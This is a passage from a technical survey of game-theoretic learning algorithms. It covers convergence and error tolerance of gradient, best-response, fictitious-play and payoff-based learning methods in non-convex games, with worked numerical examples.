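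Chao and Etesami ran 1,000 rounds of two games, one with three players and a two-dimensional state, the other with five players and a three-dimensional state. The plotted quantity fell by at most about a third in the smaller game and a little over half in the larger one, too little to demonstrate convergence. Costs also become infinite when the players destabilise the system, so the smoothness assumptions hold only while play stays away from the boundary of the stable region.

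In another experiment, two companies share a resource and have costs x² − 2xy and y² − 2xy, but the run gave both players the sum of these costs as a common objective. The adaptive algorithm reached the origin from 100 random starts, while the plain method diverged. With the separate costs, every profile with x = y is a Nash equilibrium and the plain method converges.

### What the players must share, and what noise does

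The plain method is uncoupled, since each player needs only its own gradient, but the adaptive method is coupled. To compute its side effects, player i must know how its action changes every other player's cost, both at the current profile and at each of their approximate best responses. This coupling allows the adaptive method to succeed in the saddle game, where the best responses are too steep for the smooth uncoupled rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem.

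Chao and Etesami analyse exact gradients. For the plain method, their one-round bound extends easily to noise. If the moving player's gradient carries independent measurement noise of variance σ², each round adds at most n(L + L′)α²σ²/2 to the expected gap, and the gap eventually stays below about

n²(L + L′)ασ² / (2(1 − κ)μ).

In the game with κ = ½ this is 32ασ², or 0.005 for α = 1/64 and σ = 0.1. As in the zero-sum case, smaller steps reduce the final error but slow convergence.

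The adaptive method is more sensitive to noise because it uses squared measured gradients to choose its update rule. Noise of variance σ² in each player's gradient raises the measured D by nσ² on average. This hardly matters far from equilibrium, but near it the true D is close to zero and the noise largely determines which rule applies. Noise also keeps the best-response subroutine's error from vanishing at the equilibrium, so the argument for a fixed number of inner steps no longer holds.

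### Prospect-theoretic games

If the game has a potential, a stronger assumption gives much better protection against errors. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to players who judge risk as prospect theory describes. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They avoid risk over gains, often seek it over losses, and give too much weight to small probabilities of large outcomes. Subjective value is concave for gains and convex for losses, so a player's cost, which is the negative of this value, is non-convex wherever losses are possible.

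In these games, each player chooses a number from an interval. A player's cost combines a term that all players share, up to a positive weight, with a private prospect-theoretic term that depends only on the player's own action. The game therefore has a weighted potential Φ. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues assume that Φ satisfies a proximal PL inequality over the whole profile. This version of the PL inequality applies to bounded action sets and replaces the squared gradient with the progress available from a projected gradient step. Every first-order equilibrium then minimises Φ. The assumption is stronger than the n-sided condition, which the saddle game satisfies even though its equilibrium is only a saddle point of its potential.

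In each round, their algorithm replaces Φ with a strongly convex function that lies above it everywhere and touches it at the current profile, and the players move to that function's minimum. The new function keeps the shared term unchanged and replaces each private term with its tangent plus a quadratic penalty. The excess Φ(x) − min Φ is multiplied by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1 in each round, and play converges to a Nash equilibrium that minimises the potential.

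Now suppose that the players miss the minimum in round k by an error eₖ. The next excess is at most

ρ × (current excess) + G‖eₖ‖ + (B/2)‖eₖ‖²,

where B is the Lipschitz constant of the replacement's gradient and G bounds that gradient at its minimum. The errors need not have mean zero, so the result covers bias. They also need not be summable. Each later round multiplies the effect of an old error by ρ, so errors of size 1/√k, whose sum is infinite, still leave no trace in the limit. Errors that do not fade leave a residual excess. If the minimum always lies inside the action set, G is zero and the residual is proportional to the square of the error.

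Krishnan K.S. and colleagues use this tolerance to hide private preferences. A coordinator handles the shared term, and each player handles its own private term and adds random noise to the messages it sends. The noise must fade for play to reach the equilibrium exactly, so the concealment also weakens over time.

They test the algorithm on three players who each choose a quantity to sell at a random price of 0.5, 1 or 2. Each run starts from zero and lasts 150 rounds, and the scale of the noise falls by 5% per round. The average excess at the end was 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ without noise and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ when the noise started with a variance of 5. The theorem guarantees much less. With the example's constants, ρ is about 0.955, so the bound falls only to about 0.1% of the initial excess after 150 rounds.

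At equilibrium the players sell 5.62, 5.65 and 5.91 units, about half what they would sell if they maximised expected revenue, because prospect-theoretic players value further gains less and less. The quadratic penalty must be large enough to keep the replacement function above Φ, but a larger penalty shortens every step. With about four times the penalty used in the main runs, the excess was still about 1.5 after 50 rounds without noise. Penalties below the theorem's minimum also led to the equilibrium in every run.

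## Best-response learning with shrinking errors

In each round, a best-response player looks for the action that minimises its cost against the others' actions or its beliefs about them. It usually finds this action only approximately, because it stops its optimiser early or estimates its cost from samples. In the work of Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, prospect-theoretic players can make errors of 1/√k in round k and still reach equilibrium. Other best-response methods are guaranteed to converge only if their errors have a finite sum. How much error a method tolerates depends on how strongly exact best responses move play towards equilibrium.

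### When the total error must be finite

Let e(t) be the distance from equilibrium in round t and ε(t) the size of the error made in that round. Suppose that the exact best-response map is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least a factor a < 1. Then

e(t+1) ≤ a·e(t) + ε(t).

An error made k rounds ago counts for at most aᵏ of its original size, so the distance to the equilibrium goes to zero if ε(t) does. For example, if a = ½, ε(t) = 1/t, e(1) = 1 and the errors always push away from the equilibrium, the distance is 1.5 in round 2, 0.27 in round 10 and 0.020 in round 100, and it settles close to 2/t. The distance goes to zero even though the sum of the errors, which is about 5.2 before round 100, grows without bound.

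A non-expansive map never increases distances but need not shrink them, so a = 1 and old errors may never fade. Suppose player 1 minimises ½(x − y)² and player 2 minimises ½(x + y)². The best responses are x = y and y = −x, so each round of simultaneous best responses rotates the profile by 90 degrees around the origin, the only equilibrium. If play starts at the origin and the error in each round t has size 1/t and points outwards, the profile eventually moves beyond any given distance from the origin. With errors of size 1/t², it never gets farther than π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

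If the errors have a finite total, play in this game stays bounded but keeps rotating instead of converging. Moving only halfway to the best response makes play converge, because each half-step shrinks distances by a factor of 1/√2. Half-steps are not always contractions. If both players minimise (x − y)², a half-step takes both actions to their average, and errors of 1/t that always raise both actions then move play along the line of equilibria x = y forever. This is why the standard theorems for non-expansive maps combine partial steps with errors whose total is finite.

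*On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria* (Lei, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2017) uses a lemma that also covers maps whose contraction weakens over time. The lemma assumes that the distance to equilibrium, e(t), satisfies e(t+1) ≤ q(t)e(t) + ζ(t), where ζ(t) is the error and 1 − q(t) is the share of the distance that exact play removes. The distance then tends to zero if the sum of 1 − q(t) over time is infinite and ζ(t)/(1 − q(t)) tends to zero.

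### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is a best-response method that G. W. Brown described in 1951. Each player has a finite list of actions and keeps count of how often the others have used theirs. In each round it plays a best response to those frequencies. If σₙ lists every player's frequencies after n rounds and b(σₙ) the best responses to them, then

σₙ₊₁ = σₙ + (b(σₙ) − σₙ)/(n + 1).

Researchers once hoped that these frequencies would always approach a Nash equilibrium. According to Berger (2006), Robinson proved this for zero-sum games, but Shapley then found a 3 × 3 game in which they do not. The frequencies also approach equilibrium in potential games and in generic 2 × m games, where one player has two actions, the other has m, and the costs contain no coincidental ties.

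In a finite game, a player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities, so non-convexity is not a problem. A non-convex game becomes finite if each player may use only the points of a grid. For the chase game on [−1, 1] with grid spacing 0.1, every action is within 0.05 of a grid point, and no cost has a slope above 4. In the original game, therefore, no player can gain more than 0.2 by deviating from a mixed equilibrium of the grid game. Fictitious play finds such an equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. With d variables per player, however, a grid with the same spacing has 21ᵈ points.

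The guarantee is only that the frequencies of play converge. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) calls this weak convergence and describes it as an unsatisfactory notion of learning. In matching pennies, for example, the frequencies approach one half while the players keep switching between runs of heads and runs of tails.

Convergence can also be very slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) proves that in some potential games the number of rounds needed to converge grows exponentially with the number of actions.

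### Why mistakes in fictitious play only need to vanish

An ε-best response is a strategy that costs at most ε more than a best response. In generalised weakened fictitious play, which Leslie and Collins (2006) introduced in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, players move their frequencies towards εₙ-best responses with step sizes αₙ:

σₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ₊₁)σₙ + αₙ₊₁(an εₙ-best response to σₙ + Mₙ₊₁).

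The step sizes must tend to zero and have an infinite sum, and εₙ must tend to zero, however slowly. The term Mₙ₊₁ is a disturbance, such as measurement noise. Its sum, weighted by the step sizes, over any stretch of rounds with bounded total step size must tend to zero as the stretch starts later. Under these conditions Leslie and Collins prove convergence to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, potential games and generic 2 × m games. Van der Genugten's 2000 result covered only zero-sum games and particular sequences εₙ.

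The step size αₙ multiplies both the mistake and the pull towards the best response. Suppose exact play removes a share αₙ of the distance to equilibrium. In the lemma above, 1 − q is then αₙ and ζ is αₙ times the mistake, so ζ/(1 − q) is the mistake itself. If the steps are 1/n and the mistakes are 1/log n, the mistakes displace the frequencies by an infinite total, because the sum of 1/(n log n) diverges, but convergence still holds.

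The proof does not assume such a fixed share. As the steps shrink, the frequencies follow the continuous-time rule dσ/dt ∈ b(σ) − σ, where ∈ allows for ties among best responses. Over a stretch of rounds whose steps add up to T, mistakes of size at most δ move the frequencies by at most Tδ. In the limit, the frequencies can therefore reach only sets that the continuous-time rule can keep revisiting with arbitrarily small shocks. Sets of the same kind can trap the gradient methods of Hsieh and colleagues. In the three classes of games, these sets contain only Nash equilibria, but this is not true in Shapley's game, so shrinking the mistakes doesn't help there.

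This proof has a gap, because Leslie and Collins argue that ε-best responses approach exact best responses uniformly over all beliefs as ε shrinks, and this fails near ties. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, suppose a player who wants the coins to match believes that the other plays heads with probability 0.51. Heads is the best response, but the expected payoff from tails is only 0.04 lower, so tails is an ε-best response whenever ε is at least 0.04. Swenson, Kar and colleagues (2016) repair the argument in *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* by showing that every ε-best response is close to an exact best response to some nearby belief. In the example, tails is an exact best response to the belief that the other plays heads with probability 0.50.

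Swenson and colleagues also extend the result to players who track other statistics of past play, such as the joint frequencies of all actions or the average action of a large population. Because the errors may fade at any rate, the theorem covers players who learn each other's action frequencies over a network with noisy or failing links. Earlier work on such networks required the errors to fade at some minimum rate.

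Leslie and Collins apply their theorem to three further cases:

- **Recent play counts more.** Steps of 1/√n, or even 1/log n, satisfy the conditions.
- **Players randomise.** They may play smoothed best responses, which give worse actions a small probability, if the smoothing fades over time. With random actions, the steps must also shrink faster than 1/log n.
- **Payoffs settle down.** If the game changes from round to round but converges to a limit, a best response in the current game is an ε-best response in the limit game, with ε tending to zero.

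In any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, including Shapley's game, neither player can gain more than (T + 1)/(2T) by deviating from the frequencies that fictitious play produces after T rounds. This bound never falls below half the payoff range. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) shows that a mistake of fixed size adds half its size to the bound, however many rounds are played.

### Proximal best response

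With continuous actions, a best response can jump a long way in one round. Proximal best response adds a charge for moving. In each round, every player i approximately solves

x̂ᵢ(x) = the z in Xᵢ that minimises cᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) + (μ/2)‖z − xᵢ‖²,

where μ > 0 sets the charge, and makes the solution its next action.

Lei and colleagues assume that this map is a contraction and need no potential. Suppose that each player's cost has curvature at least a in its own action and that its slope changes by at most k per unit of any other player's action. With N players, the map then shrinks distances by at least the factor

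(μ + (N − 1)k)/(μ + a),

which is below 1 when (N − 1)k < a. Since k cannot be negative, this requires a > 0, so every cost must be strongly convex.

The test can fail even when proximal best response converges. In the rotation game with a = 1 and k = 2, the costs are x²/2 + 2xy and y²/2 − 2xy. Exact simultaneous best responses double the distance from the origin each round, but proximal best response with μ = 4 multiplies it by 0.89. A proximal step in this game is a gradient step of size 1/(1 + μ), so the method converges whenever gradient play with that step size does. The test ignores the signs of the coupling terms, so it cannot detect rotation.

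For random errors, let ε(t) be the root-mean-square size of the error in round t. Lei and colleagues prove that the expected distance from equilibrium tends to zero if ε(t) does, and that play converges almost surely if the ε(t) have a finite sum. The first condition does not guarantee almost sure convergence because it allows rare large errors to keep occurring. For example, if an independent error of size 1 occurs in round t with probability 1/t, then ε(t) = 1/√t tends to zero, but with probability one such errors recur forever.

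Requiring ε(t) to have a finite sum excludes this case, but a contraction needs less. If the squares ε(t)² have a finite sum, then with probability one the squared errors do too, so both the errors and the distance tend to zero. The choice ε(t) = 1/t satisfies this weaker condition.

### How many samples each round needs

When a player's cost is an average over random outcomes, the player can solve its proximal problem by stochastic gradient descent, with one sampled outcome per step. The proximal term makes the problem strongly convex, so after T steps the mean squared error is at most Q/T for some constant Q. About Q/ε² samples are therefore enough for a root-mean-square error of ε. In round t = 100, that is 10Q samples for an error of t^(−1/4), 10,000Q for 1/t, and about 25,000Q for t^(−1.1), which has a finite sum over all rounds.

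When the best-response map is a contraction, shrinking the errors geometrically is efficient. If the errors halve each round, each round needs four times as many samples as the last, but play also approaches equilibrium geometrically, so it gets close in few rounds. The last few rounds use most of the samples. Lei and colleagues show that a total of order N/δ² gradient steps brings play within δ of equilibrium, which matches the best possible dependence on δ for stochastic convex optimisation.

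If the game has a potential, convergence does not require a contraction. In *Asynchronous Schemes for Stochastic and Misspecified Potential Games and Nonconvex Optimization* (Lei and Shanbhag, 2017), one randomly chosen player at a time takes an inexact proximal best response, possibly using outdated information about the others. With suitably shrinking errors, play converges almost surely to a connected set of Nash equilibria. The potential may be non-convex, but each player's cost must be convex in that player's own action.

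### Moreau-smoothed best response

Costs with kinks have no gradient at the kinks, which complicates both the algorithms and the contraction test. Xiao and Shanbhag (2026), in *Equilibrium Invariance, Proximality, and Surrogation*, replace each cost by its Moreau envelope,

cᵢ^η(x) = the minimum over z of cᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) + ‖z − xᵢ‖²/(2η).

The z that attains this minimum is the proximal point pᵢ, and the envelope's gradient in xᵢ is (xᵢ − pᵢ)/η. For the cost |x|, the envelope is x²/(2η) when |x| ≤ η and |x| − η/2 otherwise, which removes the kink at 0 but keeps the minimum there. Xiao and Shanbhag prove that smoothing strongly convex costs leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged for every η > 0, provided the envelope also includes the constraints on each player's actions.

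Players then apply proximal best response to the smoothed costs. For weakly convex costs, which become convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖xᵢ‖², they instead take the step

xᵢ ← xᵢ − (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(μη),

followed by a move to the nearest feasible action. With μ = 1/η, this step goes straight to the proximal point. The table gives the four versions, with the order of the total number of samples that each player needs for accuracy δ.

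| Costs | Who moves | Structure required | Limit of play | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | everyone | contraction | the unique Nash equilibrium | N/δ² |
| Strongly convex | one random player | potential | Nash equilibria | N²/(η³δ⁶) |
| Weakly convex | everyone | contraction | first-order equilibrium, up to an error of order η | N/(η²δ²) |
| Weakly convex | one random player | potential | first-order equilibria, up to an error of order η | N²/(η⁵δ⁶) |

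All four almost-sure convergence theorems assume that the errors have a finite sum. In the contraction versions, errors of 1/t would again be enough. The potential versions rely on an inequality of the form

E[P(next profile)] ≤ P(x) − (μ − 1/(2η)) Σᵢ pr(i)‖x̂ᵢ(x) − xᵢ‖² + C·ε(t),

where pr(i) is the probability that player i moves. No fixed share of P disappears each round, so the proof uses the Robbins–Siegmund lemma, which needs a finite total. If the errors merely vanish, dividing the summed inequality by the number of rounds still shows that the average squared distance between players' actions and their responses tends to zero. Individual rounds may remain bad.

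The versions for potential games need many samples because they run for K rounds, with K of order 1/δ², and use errors of 1/K in every round. Each update then takes about K² samples, for a total of about K³, or order 1/δ⁶. The power η⁵ printed in the last row appears too high, because the proof sets μ = 1/η and its steps then give η³.

The potential must also be a potential for the smoothed game, and smoothing does not always preserve it. Smoothing divides the coupling term in a quadratic cost by 1 + ηa, where a is the player's own curvature, so a game between two players with different curvatures can lose its exact potential, although a weighted one remains. Xiao and Shanbhag verify the condition for costs of the form gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ h(xⱼ), where no player's best response depends on the others. Their congestion experiment has this form, so it tests the optimiser more than learning in a game.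 In their Cournot experiment, with four firms, the expected price falls by only 0.01 per unit sold, so the firms barely affect each other.

### The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property

In a potential game with non-convex costs, the potential can decrease forever without the actions ever converging. If two players with costs f(x) + Q(x, y) and g(y) + Q(x, y) take turns playing exact proximal best responses, the potential L = f + g + Q falls each round by at least ‖step‖²/(2λ), where μ = 1/λ is the weight on the penalty for moving. The squared step lengths therefore have a finite sum, but the step lengths themselves may not, as when the kth step has length 1/k.

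The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property rules this out. In its most common form, every point near a stationary point x̄ with L(x) slightly above L(x̄) satisfies

‖∇L(x)‖ ≥ b(L(x) − L(x̄))^q

for some b > 0 and some exponent q from 0 up to 1. Where L has kinks, the shortest subgradient replaces the gradient. With q = ½ this is a local version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It compares L with its value at the nearby stationary point, not with its global minimum, so it allows saddles and poor local minima. In return it is much easier to satisfy. Łojasiewicz proved it for all analytic functions, which include polynomials and exponentials.

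The gradient of L after a round is at most a constant times the length of the step just taken. Together with the property, this bound implies that (L − L(x̄))^(1−q) falls by at least a constant times the squared length of the next step divided by the length of the current step. Adding up these decreases shows that the steps have finite total length and that play, if it stays bounded, converges to a single first-order equilibrium.

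*Convergence Rates for the Alternating Minimization Algorithm* (Bento, Mordukhovich and colleagues, 2026) gives convergence rates for each exponent. The one-variable examples are cost functions with these exponents at 0.

| Exponent q | Example | How play approaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | absolute value of x | reaches it in finitely many rounds |
| between 0 and ½ | absolute value of x to the power 3/2 (q = ⅓) | reaches it, or converges faster than any geometric rate |
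| ½ | x² | geometrically |
| between ½ and 1 | x⁴ (q = ¾) | like k^(−(1−q)/(2q−1)), which is 1/√k for x⁴ |

The result in the second row is new, as the earlier one guaranteed only a geometric rate. With λ = 0.3 and the cost in that row, a player at 0.01 moves to about 0.00045 and then to about 0.000001. This speed requires a cost that is sharp at its minimum, because a function whose gradient is Lipschitz near a minimum cannot have an exponent below ½ there.

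The limit satisfies a stronger condition than the first-order one. If L is continuous, a player that moves a distance s from the limit can lower its cost by at most s²/(2λ), which is the penalty for that move. *Learning how to Play Nash, Potential Games and Alternating Minimization Method* calls such a point an inertial Nash equilibrium. A larger λ strengthens this guarantee but can make the problem in each round harder to solve. For example, consider a single player with cost −x² on [−1, 1]. If λ < ½, the proximal problem is convex, and a player that starts at the peak x = 0 stays there. If λ = 1, the problem is not convex, but solving it takes the player to an end of the interval, where its cost is lowest.

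Bento and colleagues assume exact minimisation, so their rates say nothing about how much error play tolerates.

### Games that are neither convex nor potential

Few proofs show that best-response methods are robust in games without convexity. According to Xiao and Shanbhag, earlier best-response schemes for non-convex costs rely on a consistency condition at the limit point, which is often hard to check in advance. Their theorem for weakly convex costs under a contraction (third row of the first table above) avoids this condition, requires no potential, and allows random errors with a finite sum.

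A small game shows that the theorem can apply. Let two players choose x and y in [−1, 1] with costs

c₁ = 1 − exp(−x²) + 0.1xy and c₂ = 1 − exp(−y²) − 0.1xy.

Each cost is concave in the player's own action beyond a distance of 0.71 from zero, and the game has no potential because the coupling terms have opposite signs. With η = ½ and μ = 2, each player moves to its proximal point. The smoothed costs have curvature between 0.25 and 1 in the player's own action and coupling of at most 0.09, so each round multiplies distances by at most (2 − 0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.92. From (1, 1), exact play moves to about (0.55, 0.63) and converges to the origin, the game's Nash equilibrium.

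The theorem's sample bound has the form Q/(μ²η²ε²), so with μη = 1, a round with error ε takes Q/ε² samples, as before. If each round's error is 0.92 times the previous round's, the number of samples grows by about 18% per round.

The contraction assumption is much stronger than weak convexity. Let G be the own-gradient field of the smoothed game. If the map from x to x − G(x)/μ shrinks distances, expanding the square shows that (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) is at least a positive multiple of ‖x − y‖², so the smoothed game is monotone and its costs are convex. The original costs can be non-convex only at actions that are not proximal points. In the example, every proximal point lies within 0.63 of zero, where the costs curve upwards. If the players could choose from [−2, 2], some proximal points would lie where the costs are concave, and the assumption would fail for every μ. Xiao and Shanbhag acknowledge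 that the condition implies behaviour resembling convexity.

The example is also variationally stable, so the theorems for gradient play cover it when the step-weighted sum of the biases is finite. Variational stability allows much more non-convexity than this contraction does. For example, the sine game is variationally stable even though its costs are concave over large parts of the action set.

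## Learning from measured payoffs alone

Payoff-based learning, unlike best response, doesn't require players to know their own cost functions or see what the others do. After each round, a player knows only which action it took and what that action cost, often with measurement noise. It may not even know that other players exist. It can find out whether another action would be better only by trying it, while everyone else is experimenting too.

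### Learning automata

In finite games, the simplest payoff-based rules are learning automata. A player keeps a probability for each of its actions, draws one, and raises that action's probability in proportion to how well it did. The rule needs a positive measure of success, so let the reward be u = M − c, where c is the cost and M is a constant larger than any cost. If x lists the probabilities and eₐ has a 1 for the action just played and 0 elsewhere, the update is

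x ← x + εu(eₐ − x),

with a step size ε small enough that εu stays below 1. The probability of every other action shrinks by the factor 1 − εu.

This rule reinforces whatever action the player tries, so play can lock into a bad profile by luck. *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2011) illustrates this with the Typewriter game, in which two players each earn 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B and 2 if they choose differently. Suppose ε = 0.2 and both players start with probability ½ on each action. While they play (A, B), each player's probability of switching is multiplied by 0.6 every round. The chance that they play (A, B) in every round is the square of ½ × 0.7 × 0.82 × …, or about 4.7%. The same holds for (B, A), so at least 9% of runs end at a profile where either player could earn more by switching alone.

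The remedy is to let players tremble. With a small probability λ, a player ignores x and picks an action uniformly at random. Suppose a player with two actions almost always plays A. The probability x_B of the other action then changes per round by about

ε[x_B(u_B − u_A) + λu_B/2]

on average. If B earns more, both terms are positive and x_B grows, so play cannot stay at the bad profile. If B earns less, x_B settles near λu_B/(2(u_A − u_B)), which vanishes with λ. Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer let players tremble only when one of their probabilities is already close to 1. They prove that play almost surely ends up near the set of Nash equilibria in a class of potential games.

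### Adding an aspiration level

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, extends the guarantee beyond potential games by giving each player a memory of how well it usually does. This aspiration level ρ is a slow running average of the player's own rewards. In every round, each player

1. draws an action from x with probability 1 − λ, and uniformly at random with probability λ;
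2. measures its reward ũ, which is the true reward plus noise of size at most v;
3. sets a reinforcement strength φ, equal to ũ if ũ ≥ ρ, and otherwise to ũ − ζ(ρ − ũ) or a small constant h > 0, whichever is larger;
4. updates its probabilities, x ← x + εφ(eₐ − x);
5. updates its aspiration, ρ ← ρ + εν(ũ − ρ), where ν shrinks with ε so that aspirations adapt more slowly than probabilities.

This would be the older rule if φ always equalled ũ, but the two differ when an experiment pays less than the player's aspiration. Chasparis tests the new rule on a stag hunt in which both players earn 5 if both choose A and 4 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A earns 1 and the other earns 3. The settings are ε = ν = 0.06, h = λ = 0.04 and ζ = 30. Suppose both players have settled on B, with aspirations of 4, and one trembles to A and earns 1. The older rule would raise that player's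 probability of A from 0 to 0.06. Under the new rule, 1 − 30 × 3 is far below h, so the probability rises only to 0.0024.

### Weakly acyclic games and stochastic stability

The theorem concerns weakly acyclic games. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some finite sequence of improving moves leads to a pure Nash equilibrium, where an improving move is a change of action by one player that lowers that player's cost. Every finite potential game is weakly acyclic. Matching pennies is not, because the loser at each profile can always gain by switching, so the improving moves form a cycle. The game becomes weakly acyclic if one player gets a third action that always costs that player less than either side of the coin. The cycle remains, so the game has no potential, but that player can leave the cycle from any profile.

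Players never stop trembling, so their actions never settle permanently, and the guarantee instead describes how often the process is in each state. For each λ > 0, the process has a long-run distribution, which gives the share of rounds it spends in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays positive as λ tends to zero. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) shows that, for any game with positive rewards, the distribution concentrates as λ tends to zero on states in which every player plays a single action with probability one and has an aspiration level equal to what that action earns.

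For weakly acyclic games, Chasparis proves that the stochastically stable states are pure Nash equilibria in the limit as ε and h tend to zero. The theorem assumes that any player who deviates alone from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium profile gets a lower payoff.

The proof compares how likely different moves are. When λ is tiny, players almost always tremble one at a time, and play has time to settle in between. After a tremble, the player sticks with the new action forever with probability

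(1 − H)(1 − H²)(1 − H³)…, where H = 1 − εφ.

For small ε, the main factor in this product is exp(−π²/(6εφ)), where φ is the new reward if the tremble was an improving move and h if it made the player worse off. As h shrinks, worsening moves become much rarer than improving ones. A chain of improving moves leads from any non-equilibrium profile to an equilibrium, but leaving an equilibrium takes a worsening move, so the process spends nearly all its time at equilibria.

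The same comparison predicts which equilibrium is selected in the stag hunt. Under the older rule, a player who deviates from (A, A) still earns 3, while one who deviates from (B, B) earns 1. (B, B) is therefore harder to leave and is the stochastically stable profile, although both players prefer (A, A). With aspirations, φ = h for both deviations, so the two equilibria are equally hard to leave, and the outcome depends on how easily each is reached. From a mismatched profile, moving to (A, A) earns 5 and moving to (B, B) earns 4. The move with the higher payoff is more likely to be kept, which favors (A, A).

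In Chasparis's simulations, which averaged 10 runs per setting with and without noise, the share of rounds at (A, A) stayed small under the older rule and approached one under the new rule as the runs grew longer. The theorem's mechanism cannot explain this, because with ε = 0.06 and h = 0.04 a lone tremble leads out of an equilibrium with probability below 10⁻²⁹⁰. Joint trembles are a more likely cause. If both players tremble from (B, B) at once, each earns 5, which is above its aspiration, and its probability of A jumps from 0 to 0.3. If both tremble from (A, A), each earns 4, which is below its aspiration, and its probability of B rises only to 0.0024. The theorem leaves out joint trembles because their frequency is of order λ², but at λ = 0.04 they cause far more exits from an equilibrium than lone trembles do.

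The theorem allows only bounded noise, and the bound v must be below a tolerance δ that goes to zero along with ε and h. Larger noise can make a player misjudge whether an action is satisfactory. At (A, A) with ρ = 5, a reading of 4.9 cuts φ from 4.9 to 1.9, which slows learning but does not reverse it. More seriously, when a bad action's payoff is only slightly below the equilibrium action's, noise will often make the bad action look satisfactory, and the player will then reinforce it at full strength.

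Chasparis also applies the rule to computing tasks that choose which processor core to run on. A task's reward is its running speed, which falls as more tasks share its core. Each task can measure its own speed, even if nobody knows the speeds of the cores or the sizes of the tasks. The game is weakly acyclic because a task gains by moving only if its new core, with the task on it, is less loaded than its old core was. With m identical cores, the highest load at any pure equilibrium is at most 2m/(m + 1) times the lowest achievable, or about 1.82 times with 10 cores.

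### Why random experiments help

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem covers only smooth deterministic rules, and their later work showed that players who experiment at random can reach pure equilibria. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) shows why random search could work even when the only equilibria are mixed. It studies satisficing paths, which are sequences of strategy profiles in which any player already playing a best response keeps its strategy, while the others may switch to any strategy. The paper proves that in every finite game, from any starting profile, some satisficing path reaches a Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps.

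Their construction looks for switches that leave more players unsatisfied, rather than switches that make unsatisfied players better off, because only unsatisfied players are free to move. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads. The player who wants the coins to match is satisfied and the other is not. If the second player switches to tails, it becomes satisfied and the first does not, and the two can keep switching in turn forever. Suppose the second player instead plays tails with probability 0.6. This is not a best response to heads, so the second player is still unsatisfied. The first player's best response is now tails, so it is unsatisfied too. Both are then free to jump together to the equilibrium, where each plays heads with probability ½.

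Under the smooth rules of the 2003 theorem, a player must also stay put at a best response, and smoothness then determines how it behaves nearby. Random jumps are not constrained this way. In regret testing, an algorithm that Yongacoglu and colleagues cite, a player keeps a strategy that came close enough to the best possible result and otherwise draws a new one at random. The draws eventually follow a path that leads near an equilibrium. The theorem that such paths exist gives no bound on how long random draws take to find one, and random search does not remove the hardness of computing equilibria.

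### Estimating a slope from two costs

With continuous actions, a player cannot try every action, but it can compare costs at two nearby ones. Suppose that it has a single variable and measures its cost at x + s and x − s while the others stay put. By Taylor's theorem,

[c(x + s) − c(x − s)] / (2s) = c′(x) + s²c‴(x)/6 + smaller terms.

The second term on the right is a bias that shrinks with the square of the probing distance s. If each measurement also has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate has a random error of standard deviation σ/(√2·s), which grows as s shrinks.

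In the sine game, player 1's cost, x² + 3 sin²x + xy, has third derivative −12 with respect to x at x = π/4. The errors at this point with σ = 0.01 are as follows.

| Probing distance s | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.014 |
| 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | −0.0002 | 0.71 |

The value of s in the middle row nearly minimises the mean squared error of a single estimate. A player that learns over many rounds should start with a larger s and shrink it, because averaging over rounds reduces the noise but not the bias.

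When everyone probes at once, each player's estimate also picks up the others' probes. Let players 1 and 2 toss fair coins z₁ and z₂, each +1 or −1, and measure their costs at (x + sz₁, y + sz₂) and (x − sz₁, y − sz₂). Player 1 multiplies its cost difference by z₁/(2s) and obtains, up to the bias,

∂c₁/∂x + z₁z₂·∂c₁/∂y.

The coins are independent, so the second term averages to zero. The other player's experiments act like measurement noise whose size does not grow as s shrinks.

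### A rule based only on changes in a player's own payoff

*Learning with minimal information in continuous games* by Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2020) turns this idea into a rule that requires almost nothing of the players. Each player's action is a number xᵢ ≥ 0. In round n, the player

1. plays xᵢ and notes its cost;
2. tosses a fair coin zᵢ = ±1, plays xᵢ + zᵢ/(n + 1), and notes the change Δcᵢ in its cost;
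3. moves to xᵢ − zᵢ·Δcᵢ·xᵢ.

If the experiment lowered its cost, the player moves in the same direction, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. The update does not divide the change in cost, Δcᵢ, by the probing distance. Since Δcᵢ is about 1/(n + 1) times a slope, the steps shrink as the probe shrinks. The factor xᵢ makes movements smaller near zero and keeps actions positive.

This simplification makes the method sensitive to noise in the costs, which Bervoets and colleagues assume are measured exactly. If each measurement had independent noise with standard deviation 0.01, then after 1,000 rounds the true change in cost would be about 0.001 times the slope, while the noise in Δcᵢ would still have standard deviation 0.014. Every round would then multiply the action by a random factor that does not approach 1, and play would never settle. A noise-tolerant version would need separate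 sequences for probes and steps, as in the general conditions for payoff-based learning.

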